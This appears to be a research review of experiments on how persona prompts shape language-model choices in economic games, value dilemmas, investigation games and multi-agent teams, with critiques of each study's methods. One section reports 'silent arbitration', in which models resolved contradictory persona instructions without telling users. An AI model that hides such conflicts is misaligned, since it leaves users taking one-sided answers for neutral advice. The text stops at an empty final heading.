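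The paper's conclusion that personas have less influence than reframing or steering rests on an uneven comparison. The steering vector comes from one-line descriptions that name selfishness or fairness, while the personas are life stories that mention neither. A fair comparison would also have to use those one-line descriptions as persona prompts. Phelps and Russell's results suggest that such prompts would work, at least in older models.

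Biographical details can have some effect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that personas such as occupations significantly changed the preferences that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models showed in economic games. This is compatible with the Federal Reserve results, because a difference can be statistically reliable and still explain only a few per cent of the variation.

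Wang and colleagues also measured whether each model's choices were consistent with one another. They gave it 25 budgets to divide and computed an index that equals 1 when some stable set of preferences could explain all the choices. The models averaged between 0.95 and 1 without a persona. None of the 14 personas, including the mathematician, changed those averages significantly, though a persona may still change what a model chooses.

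### Two small studies

A 2026 experiment used Split or Steal, a game in which two players share a prize if both choose "split". If only one chooses "steal", that player takes everything, and if both do, neither gets anything. Four small open models played in European Portuguese against an opponent run by GPT-4.1 mini. Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated consistently, while the two Gemma models varied more. Models with prosocial and principled personas cooperated most consistently, and those with analytical personas were more likely to exploit the opponent.

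The experiment had 160 sessions of 15 rounds each, or about 40 sessions per model, split among several personas and settings. Rounds within a session influence each other, so they aren't independent evidence. An experiment of this size can reveal large differences between models, but its ranking of personas is tentative.

The chess study *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* tested four prompts on 199 positions. Moves matched those from the neutral prompt 26% of the time under an aggressive persona, 17% under a defensive one, and 29.5% under a beginner persona focused on winning pieces. These figures alone don't establish a strong effect, because many positions have several reasonable moves and a model's output is partly random. If repeated runs of the neutral prompt produced the same move only 30% of the time, the beginner persona would have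 changed almost nothing.

The quality and style of the moves are more informative. The aggressive persona scored highest on a measure of attack and played less accurately than the neutral prompt. The defensive persona played best, with 70.5% of its moves rated "best" or "good". The personas may therefore have changed both the model's style and how well it played.

### Personas that name the behaviour

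In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied the Theory of Planned Behaviour to persona prompts. Each persona stated an attitude to risk and an intention, such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." None mentioned the task.

Llama 3.3-70B then played 120 rounds of a foraging game with nine locations. Location 1 gives 1 point, location 2 gives 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. A predator attacks more often at higher-numbered locations, and each attack takes away 10 points. The model had to learn the odds of an attack from experience.

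Okada and colleagues summarised each player's attitude to risk with a number θ. If V is the player's estimate of the chance of avoiding an attack and r is the reward, the value of a location is

V·r^θ − (1 − V)·10^θ

With θ = 1, the player takes the points at face value. Suppose location 3, which pays 9 points, is safe 90% of the time, and location 9 is safe 20% of the time. Their values are 7.1 and 8.2, so the player slightly prefers location 9. With θ = 0.33, the values are 1.6 and −0.9, so the player stays at location 3. With θ = 1.4, they are 17 and 74, so location 9 is far more attractive.

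The researchers tested eight personas and kept three for their main experiment:

| Player | θ in the initial test | Average location in the main experiment | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Averse" persona | 0.33 | 3.1 | 15% |
| "Neutral" persona | 0.70 | 4.5 | 27% |
| "Risky" persona | 1.40 | 7.2 | 58% |
| People | 0.74 | 4.9 | 33% |

A difference of four locations out of nine is a large change in behaviour, but the behaviour did not always match the persona's text. The text of the "averse" persona defined the best choice as the one with the highest average payoff, gave gains and losses equal weight, and included no preference for safety. Yet this persona earned 7.7 points per round, about half of the 14.7 earned by the "risky" persona. The two personas that did include a preference for safety never left location 1, much as the fear prompt stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling at all.

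In a smaller test with ten agents at each of five levels, Okada and colleagues compared these statements of intention with plain labels, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and with statements based on the Big Five. The labels worked as well as the intentions, with θ ranging from 0 to about 1.35 for both. Both name risk, which may matter more than stating an intention.

The Big Five statements also clearly changed the choices, though over a narrower range, from 0.07 to 0.92. Okada and colleagues add that these statements disturbed how the model learned from attacks. But the model's learning rate varied even more with the other two kinds of text.

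The contrast with *The Personality Illusion* may depend on the model. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, Llama 3.3-70B was one of the two models whose answers still predicted their behaviour across separate conversations, so it may be unusually responsive. The prompt for every decision also repeated the persona, which gave its effect little chance to fade.

### Choices that a persona should not affect

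A persona that changes the intended choice can also change others. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two phone cases for a simulated user. The cases differed only in colour, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. When the researchers changed the user from cautious to risk-seeking, the models often chose a different colour.

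For a choice between two options, their measure of this spillover is simple:

S = |P(tangerine, risk-seeking user) − P(tangerine, cautious user)|

If the model picks tangerine 80% of the time for the risk-seeking user and 50% for the cautious one, S is 0.30. Ren and colleagues counted any value above 0.15 as a shift.

A shift can be reasonable if the prompt says nothing about colour, because a person who enjoys risk may also like bright things. The researchers therefore added to the prompt either that the user had a strong colour preference or that the user had none. They tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in 477 invented situations, some of which paired other attributes, such as patience and sound. The choice shifted in at most 3.6% of situations when the prompt stated a preference, but in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when it said the user had none.

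If a user has no colour preference, how often each colour is chosen shouldn't depend on the user's attitude to risk, though the split needn't be even. One explanation is that when the model must choose between two equally good options, it has no other basis for choosing, so even a weak association between boldness and bright colours can decide the choice. A stated preference gives the model a stronger reason than that association.

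This can also distort the effect that a researcher wants to measure. In another test, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for a user with no colour preference. The researchers told the models that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, the models chose the volatile fund 95.0 percentage points more often for risk-seeking users than for cautious ones. With the colours swapped, the difference fell to 69.5 points.

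That average gap of 25.5 points comes from three of the five models, while the other two showed almost no gap. Two of the affected models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, so both would have passed a manipulation check.

Giving every simulated user a colour preference is not a good solution, because some people have none. It can also weaken the intended effect. When the prompt included a preference at the muted or quiet end of the scale, Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of its response to the main attribute. Trait personas may have similar side effects. In the study by Han and colleagues, the self-regulation persona was easier to detect from conscientiousness scores than from self-regulation scores.

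### Which descriptions change choices

The experiments suggest that a persona changes choices most when it names the disposition the task measures, such as selfishness in a game about sharing money or risk tolerance in a game about risk. Demographic profiles and broad traits more often change how a model describes itself or explains a decision than what it chooses. Gemma 3's response to biographies and Llama 3.3-70B's response to Big Five statements are exceptions, so this is a tendency that varies by model.

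The comparison is also indirect, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. A better test would have the same models play the same game with a biography, a trait, a plain label or a stated intention, then report how much each description changes the dollar amounts they choose.

The closer a description comes to naming an action, the more likely it is to become a behavioural anchor, a way of acting that the model keeps across tasks. The drawback for researchers who want to simulate people is that such a description leaves less for the model to infer about how that kind of person would behave. If a prompt says that someone keeps as much money as possible, a small gift in the dictator game shows only that the model followed the description.

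## When a persona conflicts with payoffs or with other instructions

In the dictator game, a selfish persona doesn't conflict with the payoffs, because a player who gives less keeps more. But developers often write prompts in which the two do conflict. A company might tell a purchasing agent to be warm and generous with suppliers but also to pay them as little as possible. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know which instruction influences it more. Researchers have tested this by giving models personas that conflict with payoffs, stated goals or other personas.

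### Nash equilibrium

Game theorists often predict the choices of self-interested players by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can earn more by changing only their own. Suppose two neighbouring factories, A and B, each choose between clean and polluting production. This invented table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit first:

| | B is clean | B pollutes |
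|---|---|---|
| A is clean | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A pollutes | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both factories are clean, either one can raise its profit from 4 to 6 by polluting, so this is not an equilibrium. If both pollute, a factory that switches to clean production on its own drops from 2 to 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This is the equilibrium, although both would earn more if both were clean.

If the government taxes each polluter 3 million, polluting next to a clean neighbour earns 3 instead of 6, less than the 4 from staying clean. Polluting next to a polluter loses 1, while staying clean still earns 1. The only equilibrium is now for both to be clean. An environmentalist persona would conflict with the payoffs before the tax and agree with them afterwards.

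### Four roles in 53 scenarios

Manoranjan and Gaikwad used a larger game of this kind to test whether models follow personas or payoffs. An industrialist chooses between polluting and clean production, a government decides whether to regulate, an activist decides whether to campaign, and a citizen buys either cheap or green goods. The two most important of the 16 possible combinations are the "Green Transition", in which all four players make the environmentally friendly choice, and the "Tragedy of the Commons", in which none of them does.

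GPT-5-mini wrote the 53 scenarios. In 12 of them, an economic crisis such as the trade embargo described earlier makes the Tragedy the equilibrium. The analysis treats the other 41 as favouring the Green Transition. In one of these, a carbon tax of $200 a ton makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting.

The models were Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (all 2024). Each model played every scenario five times in each of four conditions, with or without personas and with the payoffs either shown in a table or left for it to infer from the story.

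When the payoffs were hidden, removing the personas made little difference. All four models reached the equilibrium in 0% to 7% of runs in the economic scenarios and in 89% to 100% of runs in the green ones. These are the results with the payoffs shown:

| Model | Economic scenarios, with personas | Economic scenarios, without personas | Green scenarios, with personas | Green scenarios, without personas |
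|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |

Without personas, both Qwen models usually reached the payoff-driven outcome in the economic scenarios. In the green scenarios, all four models reached the equilibrium less often without personas, and Qwen-32B rarely reached it.

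The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of scenarios. Because most of them favoured the green outcome, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 58% of all runs with personas and 33% without. If half the scenarios had favoured each outcome, the same results would have averaged 37% with personas and 53% without.

### How much of this the personas explain

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that role identity overrides payoffs. The Qwen results support a version of this claim. When shown the payoffs, both Qwen models usually reached the payoff-driven outcome without personas and never with them. Llama and Mistral never reached it in any condition, so the personas cannot have prevented it. Those two models may be unable to use a payoff table with 16 entries, or they may prefer green choices so strongly that they make them even without a persona.

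In the economic scenarios with hidden payoffs, personas raised the share of runs in which all four players made the green choice from 27% to 45% for Llama and from 22% to 58% for Mistral.

Even with the personas present, showing the payoffs reduced the share of all-green outcomes in the economic scenarios to zero in every model. The runs ended in mixtures that were neither all green nor all self-interested. The personas therefore did not completely override the payoffs. If they had, Llama and Mistral would have kept making the same green choices.

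The study's Tragedy rate doesn't show how each player behaved in those mixtures. A run counts as a Tragedy only if all four players make the self-interested choice, so a single activist who always campaigns is enough to bring the rate to zero. The activist's persona encourages campaigning, because it describes someone who presses for "ambitious climate action" and loses momentum by staying silent. The industrialist may still follow the payoffs. In one published example, Qwen-7B played the industrialist with a persona and chose to pollute because polluting earned 15 or 14 points and clean production earned very little. The rate at which each role made the self-interested choice would show whether all four players went against the payoffs or only one or two did.

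The same rule exaggerates the failure in the green scenarios. If four players independently choose green 64% of the time, all four do so in 0.64⁴, or 17%, of runs. That matches the result for Qwen-32B without personas, so its players may still have chosen green more than half the time. But even 64% is low for a model supposed to follow payoffs, because a player who read the table correctly would choose green nearly every time. The 90% in the economic scenarios may therefore reflect a general lean towards self-interest as well as strategic reasoning.

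Removing the persona also added a goal and framed the situation as a game, because the neutral prompt replaced the role description with the words "You are a player in a strategic game" and an instruction to choose the best response to the others' expected actions. Some of the change in the Qwen models could come from this new text. An additional condition with neither text would separate the two effects.

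The models' written reasons do little to explain their choices. Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted keywords and found game-theory terms in 99.7% of Qwen-32B's explanations when it was given the payoffs and no persona. Llama and Mistral also used such terms often when given the payoffs, but they never reached the payoff-driven outcome. The keyword lists are also crude, since they count "just" and "right" as moral language and "now" as short-term thinking.

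An explanation from Qwen-7B suggests that the green choices did not always come from the role. In a scenario with 20% unemployment and suspended environmental rules, polluting was clearly more profitable, and so better suited to the industrialist persona, which prefers "profitability and flexibility". Qwen-7B, which had to infer the payoffs from the story, identified polluting as the more profitable option but chose clean production, citing sustainability and ethics.

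### Personas and emotions against a stated goal

An instruction such as "maximise your earnings" competes with a persona more directly than a payoff table does, because the table lists what each choice earns without instructing the model to maximise it.

The climate game came close to this test. Whenever the prompt showed the payoffs, it also told the players to identify a Nash equilibrium. Even with that instruction, the two Qwen models never reached one in the economic scenarios when they had personas, but usually did without them. The appendix contains a version of the persona prompt that tells agents to put payoffs first. Results from that version could show whether a firmer goal reverses the effect, but Manoranjan and Gaikwad do not report them separately.

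The study by Tak and colleagues indirectly compares the effects of emotional prompts with and without a stated goal. The prompts only slightly affected its tests of consistent preferences, two of which told the model to maximise its money, but had a large effect on the later gambles, which lacked that instruction. The instruction may have reduced the effect of the emotional prompts. However, the tasks differ in other ways, so a convincing comparison would need to use the same gambles with and without the instruction.

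In Mozikov and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, anger led to more defection despite the goal of a high score. This is weaker evidence than it seems that anger overrode the goal, because defecting can also satisfy a short-sighted reading of that goal.

Refusing a final offer creates a clearer conflict, because it always costs the refusing player money. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) had pairs of GPT-4-turbo agents with Big Five personas divide goods over six rounds. If they failed to agree, neither got anything. A player who cares only about the payoff should accept any final offer above zero, so when the agents divide $100, the player who makes the last offer should get $99 and the other $1. But in the 130 games over several goods that reached the last round, agents refused the final offer 64 times. Every agent had a personality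 prompt, so some of these refusals may reflect how GPT-4-turbo bargains by default.

Some explicit instructions set rules for the answer instead of a goal in a game. In the study by Ji and colleagues, assigning roles made all eight models break formal rules more often, but more than half of the answers with a role still followed every rule.

### Roles and instructions about values in newer models

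The models in the climate game were small and at least a year old when the study appeared. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They wrote dilemmas that set two of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values against each other.

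One dilemma, about a government plan to monitor all private data to prevent terrorism, sets security against self-direction (the freedom to think and act independently). Each model answered once without a role, once in support of a role favouring one value (such as a security official), and once in support of a role favouring the other (such as a civil-rights activist). GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed the value in question.

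If roles work as intended, the rating for security should be highest with the official role, lower with no role, and lowest with the activist role. Across ten models and ten values, 93 of 100 such comparisons showed the expected order. The average gap between supporting and opposing roles was 2.5 points, a large shift on a six-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", and named one of the ten values as that principle. The named value then ranked first in all 20 tests. Without the instruction, power had ranked ninth in GPT-5.2 and last in Qwen3-Max.

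Both a role and an explicit instruction can therefore reorder the values that current models express. But the experiment tested them separately, so it doesn't show which would have more influence if a model were given the security official's role and told to put freedom first. It also measured what the models argued for in writing, and the prompts asked them to support the assigned side. An agent that has to give up money or fail at its task to stay in character faces a stronger conflict.

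### Two opposing personas in one prompt

The studies so far set a persona against something other than a persona, such as a table of numbers or a formatting rule. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) instead put two opposing personas in the same system prompt, without indicating which should take priority. In one case, the model was told to be both a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, and the user asked whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. Other pairs combined a buyer with a seller, a conservative with a progressive, and an analyst who reports every number with an explainer who leaves the figures out.

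There were eight pairs, each with 20 tasks, of which half suited one persona and half the other. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified the answers:

| How the answer handled the conflict | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Took one persona's side | 45% |
| Blended the two into one position | 30% |
| Presented the two views separately | 23% |
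| Refused or asked which persona to follow | 2% |

Across all pairs, the one-sided answers were split almost evenly between the persona the researchers listed first and the one they listed second, but within individual pairs they often favored one persona. Answers took the buyer's side more often than the seller's by 34 percentage points, and they almost never sided entirely with the number-loving analyst.

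The blended answers were not always balanced either. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each answer from −2 (entirely the first persona) to +2 (entirely the second), and 35% of the blended answers were off the midpoint. Among the blended answers for the buyer and seller, 62% leaned towards the buyer. Digit counts, which need no judge, confirm a similar lean for the analyst and the plain explainer, since many answers with both personas contained far fewer digits than those with the analyst alone.

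These labels involve a fair amount of judgment. A second judge, GLM-5.2, found nearly the same shares of one-sided, blended and separate answers, but put 54% of the blended answers off the midpoint, compared with the first judge's 35%. It seems well supported that models often take a side, but less certain how many blended answers lean toward one side.

### Whether the model mentions the conflict

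Lee and colleagues call the pattern "silent arbitration" because the models often chose between the personas without telling the user. In ordinary tasks, 50% of answers did not mention any tension, 43% mentioned a tension without describing the personas as incompatible, and 7% described them as incompatible. When the researchers asked directly whether the personas were compatible, 96% of answers raised a conflict, and 33% said that the two could not both be satisfied. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap between the direct question and the tasks, while Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict unprompted.

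The gap suggests that the models could recognise the conflicts they did not mention. However, a question about compatibility encourages a model to look for problems. All eight pairs were in conflict, so the study does not show how often the models would report a conflict between compatible personas, such as a dentist and a football fan.

The instructions may also have discouraged the model from mentioning the conflict. Two of the three main prompt versions told it to respond to the user in the first person as the person described, and the third asked it to answer from a "single, combined identity". Discussing the contradictory instructions would mean stepping out of that role. Users would still be misled if they took the answer for neutral advice, but the model may be following the prompt closely rather than hiding something. Adding a line such as "mention any conflict in your instructions"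 would be an easy way to test this.

### How the wording changes the outcome

The three versions of the prompt described the same pair of personas. One named a single person who is both ("You are both a risk-taker and a risk-avoider"). Another listed two personas that the model holds at once and described each in turn. The last merged the two descriptions and left out the names. Listing the personas in turn made separate viewpoints more common, and merging the descriptions made one-sided answers more common.

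Lee and colleagues measured the size of these changes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose one wording leads to 50% one-sided, 30% blended and 20% separate answers, and another leads to 30%, 30% and 40%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, and half their sum is 20 points, a distance of 0.20. This means a fifth of the answers would have to change category to turn one set of results into the other.

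The average distance between the three versions was 0.28, compared with 0.03 between four paraphrases of the first version. The paraphrases only replaced "both A and B" with phrases such as "A as well as B". The comparison shows that the framing matters more than the connecting words, but heavier paraphrases might have had a larger effect.

The effect also varied by topic. The distance between the three versions was 0.61 for the introvert and the extravert but only 0.12 for a duty-based and a consequence-based moral theory. A developer who describes a model's role in one merged paragraph instead of two could therefore change how the model handles a contradiction without meaning to.

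### Why one instruction wins

The most obvious explanation is that the models gave priority to the system prompt. Developers commonly train models to treat some sources of instructions as more authoritative than others, usually the system prompt over the user's message. In the climate game, the system prompt contained the role description and the user's message contained the scenario. In the neutral condition, the instruction to choose a best response replaced the role description. A model that gives the system prompt the most weight would stay in character when assigned a role and look for an equilibrium in the neutral condition, which is roughly what the Qwen models did in the economic scenarios.

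The green scenarios fit this explanation badly, because an instruction to choose a best response should have helped there too. Priority also cannot explain the results of Lee and colleagues, because they put both personas in the same system prompt and one side still often won. Placement can matter in other cases, as it did for Gemma 3's offers in the Federal Reserve study by Cook and colleagues. Swapping the positions of the role and the goal in the climate game would test the priority explanation directly.

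The order of the personas had only a small effect overall in these short prompts. Among answers that leaned towards one of two opposing personas, 52.5% leaned towards the one named first. Order mattered more for some pairs. On the scale from −2 to +2, answers leaned towards the buyer by 0.99 points when the prompt named the buyer first and by 0.17 when it named the seller first. With the conservative and progressive pair, answers leaned more strongly towards the progressive when that persona came last, so a general preference for the first or last instruction cannot explain both results.

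The evidence is mixed on whether models follow the more specific of two conflicting instructions. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, a stated colour preference almost eliminated the influence of a simulated user's attitude to risk on the choice of colour, which fits the idea. But in a study by Ji and colleagues, a broad role such as "analyst" made models break formal rules more often, even though rules like a ban on commas are very specific.

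Finally, training may give models cooperative or prosocial defaults that a persona only reinforces. Manoranjan and Gaikwad cite earlier studies in which language models cooperated even when self-interest paid more. In their experiment, models without personas reached the green outcome in at least 95% of green scenarios when they had to infer the payoffs, and rarely or never reached the payoff-driven outcome in the economic ones. The industrialist who chose clean production against his interests fits this explanation better than the idea that models always follow their roles.

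Zhang and colleagues found similar defaults in newer models. They asked ten models to criticise each value and rated the answers from −2 (critical) to +2 (favourable). Answers about universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, still averaged +0.79, and no model's average was negative. When the models were asked for a positive view of power, their answers averaged −0.06. A persona that values environmental protection therefore fits the models' defaults better than one that values dominance.

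However, instructions and payoffs can override a model's defaults. Both models that were told to treat power as the supreme principle then ranked it first, and Qwen-32B's players reached the all-green outcome in only 17% of the green scenarios when they saw the payoffs and had no personas. Lee and colleagues also ran each model with no persona, so their data could test the role of defaults more directly. If defaults decide these conflicts, the persona that wins should be the one whose answers are closest to those the model gives without a persona.

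## How the task decides whether a persona changes the result

Developers often reuse a persona for a new task. For example, a "thorough" assistant that handled IT tickets last month might research suppliers this month. The persona's text stays the same, but the story, the possible actions and the measure of success change. Two studies from the summer of 2026 kept the personas fixed and changed the task. One changed only the story around a puzzle, while the other moved teams of agents from writing code to planning research and negotiating prices.

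### One puzzle, three stories

For *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same structure. The model plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer with an urgent IT ticket, or a detective investigating a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages, from identifying the general type of problem to working out how to fix it or how the thief did it. At every turn, the model picks from a menu of four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage and carries only its answer into the next.

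The ten personas describe ways of learning. For example, the "social collaborative" persona prefers conversation, the "hands-on practical" one prefers testing, and the "big-picture conceptual" one skims the details. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) each played seven scenarios of each game three times with every persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The story had a large effect on what the models did. These are GPT-4o's average shares of each action, with moves making up the rest:

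| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| IT ticket | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues call such a tendency a narrative prior, because the story triggers it regardless of the task's structure. They think it comes from the training data, where people facing an illness consult others, IT staff read documentation and detectives look for forensic evidence.

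For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in each action's share as the persona did. The difference was smaller for moving, and in Llama the persona explained slightly more than the story (25% against 21%).

Two further tests with GPT-4o support the idea of a narrative prior. In the first, the researchers replaced the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" to check whether the model was just matching the word "read" to an IT setting. None of the three tendencies weakened, and talking on the island rose from 31% to 52%, although this test had only 21 sessions. In the second, they wrote a fourth game about a kitchen inspector and correctly predicted that it would produce more talking than the average of the first three (21.3% against 17.7%). This prediction was easy to meet because the IT game lowers the average, and the island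 and mansion games alone average 23.5%.

### Success within a single story

The ratio of 5 to 31 describes which actions the models chose, not whether they solved the case. Within a single story, success rates ranged from 0% with some personas to 100% with others. Each model had 21 sessions per persona in each game, so chance can't explain a range that wide. A persona can therefore decide whether a model succeeds, even when the story explains most of the variation in reading, talking and testing. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in success the story explains, so it's unclear whether the story or the persona affects success more.

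Wang and colleagues also report whether the habits triggered by the stories helped the models succeed. In the IT game, all three models succeeded more often in sessions with more reading. On the island, more talking was associated with less success in GPT-4o (a correlation of −0.29) but more success in Llama (+0.18). In the mansion, more testing was associated with less success in two models and was unrelated to success in GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the habits hurt more often than they help, but the negative correlations could also arise because a model that is stuck keeps asking questions for longer.

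The comparison also partly confounds story with persona, because each story assigns the model a job. "You are a detective" is a persona prompt too, so some of the story's apparent effect may come from that role. Testing the same stolen-diamond story with the model as a student, an engineer and a detective would separate the two effects.

### Recognising a persona in another story

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of ten personas was used, based on 16 measures of behaviour such as the share of talking and the number of locations visited. It was right 31.9% of the time when trained and tested on the same story, but 10.4% of the time when trained on one story and tested on another. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

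The classifier's errors suggest that it may fail on a new story because the amount of talking changes, not because personas lose all their effect. After training on the IT game, it labelled 97% of the island sessions "social collaborative". Models rarely talk in the IT game, so one that talks a lot there probably has that persona, but on the island nearly every model talks a lot. The classifier would make the same error even if models with the social persona still talked more than those with the other nine.

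The Behavioral Consistency Index avoids this problem by comparing each persona with the others in the same game. For each measure of behaviour, it uses

z = (the persona's average − the average of all personas) / standard deviation across personas

Suppose the ten personas spend an average of 29% of their actions talking on the island, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the social persona spends 35%. Its z is +1. In the IT game the average is 6%, the standard deviation is 3 points and the social persona spends 12%, so its z is +2. It talks far less than on the island but stands out even more. With invented values for two more measures and the third game, its profiles might be:

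| Game | Talking | Reading | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| IT | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mansion | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The index is the average correlation between the rows. The island and IT rows correlate at 0.87, the island and mansion rows at −0.50, and the IT and mansion rows at 0, so the index is 0.12. A persona that stood out in exactly the same way in every game would score 1.

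In the real data, the social persona had the highest average over the three models, 0.44, and the big-picture persona had the lowest, −0.13. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33, so values below that threshold may be due to chance. The social persona passed the threshold in Llama (0.80) but not in GPT-OSS (0.29) or GPT-4o (0.22). No other persona passed it in GPT-4o either.

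### Removing the action words

Wang and colleagues suspected that the social persona carries over from one task to the next because words like "conversation" point directly to an action on the menu. To test this, they rewrote the persona without the action words. "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" became "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making." GPT-4o then played 63 sessions with each version.

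The index fell from 0.22 to 0.01, the 95% drop that the paper highlights. The effect is less certain than the percentage suggests, because the starting value was already within the range that random labels produce. Nearly all of the drop came from one pair of games, IT and the mansion, whose correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.22.

The amount of talking is better evidence. With the original wording, the social persona's z for talking was +0.31 on the island, +0.88 in the IT game and +0.72 in the mansion. The rewrite cut all three by more than half, to +0.12, +0.34 and +0.15. The wording clearly affected the behaviour, but it is less clear which difference in wording was responsible, because the rewrite is also much harder to understand. A plain sentence with no action in it, such as "You like to reach an understanding together with other people", would be a better comparison.

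In a second test, the index for a persona that wants to examine every source once reportedly fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. But elsewhere in the paper, the same persona has an index of about zero in GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also report that the number of anchors explains 65% of the variation in the index. This was almost guaranteed, because they count a measure as an anchor if the persona deviates on it in the same direction in all three games, which is roughly what the index measures. An independent test, the number of action words in the persona's text, did not significantly predict which personas the classifier could recognise in a new story. The "quick intuitive" persona contains no action words but still had one of the highest index values, perhaps because skimming and moving on is a distinctive way to play.

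*LUDOBENCH* (2026), a study of six models playing the board game Ludo, also gives mixed support. Most personas had weak effects, and the greedy persona, which had the concrete goal of advancing towards home, had the strongest effects overall. But Qwen-2.5-7B also responded strongly to a vague instruction to play aggressively, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose to capture a piece rather than move to safety more often when told to play safely (88% of the time instead of 66%).

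Stating the action works better than hinting at it, though the story still matters. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing. The share of the required action rose in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game, but its final level still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points. The exception was the instruction to test in the mansion, which had no effect. Wang and colleagues think the detective story had already pushed testing to its limit. That is hard to believe, because testing made up less than a fifth of the actions and rose to 32% in the experiment with coded names.

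### When the story matters less

Stories don't always change behaviour this much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players choose how many tokens to put into a shared pot. Describing the game as a community project didn't change the main pattern. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed a lot, while o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still mostly held back. *Framing the Game* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to the context of a game and GPT-4 mainly to its structure. In *LUDOBENCH*, telling a model that an opponent had recently captured one of its pieces changed 33% of Qwen-Plus's moves and 20% of DeepSeek's on identical boards, but at most 6% of the other four models' moves.

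One difference is that the rules of the public goods game state the payoff for each choice. In the investigation games, nothing indicates whether a document or a witness will be more useful, so the model has to guess, and the story is its best clue. Stated payoffs don't always prevent the story from influencing choices, though, as Llama 4 Scout's offers in the currency-trade version of the dictator game showed.

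### Teams of disagreeable agents

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested the effect of low agreeableness on tasks that differed in much more than their story. They gave every agent in a team a prompt that began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". The teams used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 or DeepSeek V3.1.

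The tasks came from *MultiAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark for groups of agents. In the coding task, three agents write a small computer game together. In the research task, five agents develop a research proposal. In both, a language model follows the work and counts the milestones the team reaches. In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a consumer product.

To measure how the teams talked, Keluskar and colleagues had a model label the questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements in each message. They then calculated the share that kept the discussion open:

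φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) / (all four kinds)

GPT-4o's coding teams had a φ of 0.44 without a persona, so more than half of the labelled acts accepted something a teammate had said. With the disagreeable persona, φ rose to 0.93, and it reached 0.93 to 0.95 in the other three models, but the models differed in tone. One of Claude's agents opened with "Listen up, you incompetent fool." GPT-4o disagreed just as often but never became hostile, and DeepSeek mostly issued curt suggestions.

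The results changed much less evenly. In this table, each cell gives the result without a persona and then with the disagreeable one:

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

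In coding, the drop was statistically significant only for Grok-3, while in research it was significant for every model except Claude. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the output. A program has to follow the rules of its programming language and meet the specification, which leaves few acceptable solutions, so a hostile team produces much the same file as a friendly one. A research proposal has no such rules, so the quality of the discussion directly affects the text.

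### Does code protect the result?

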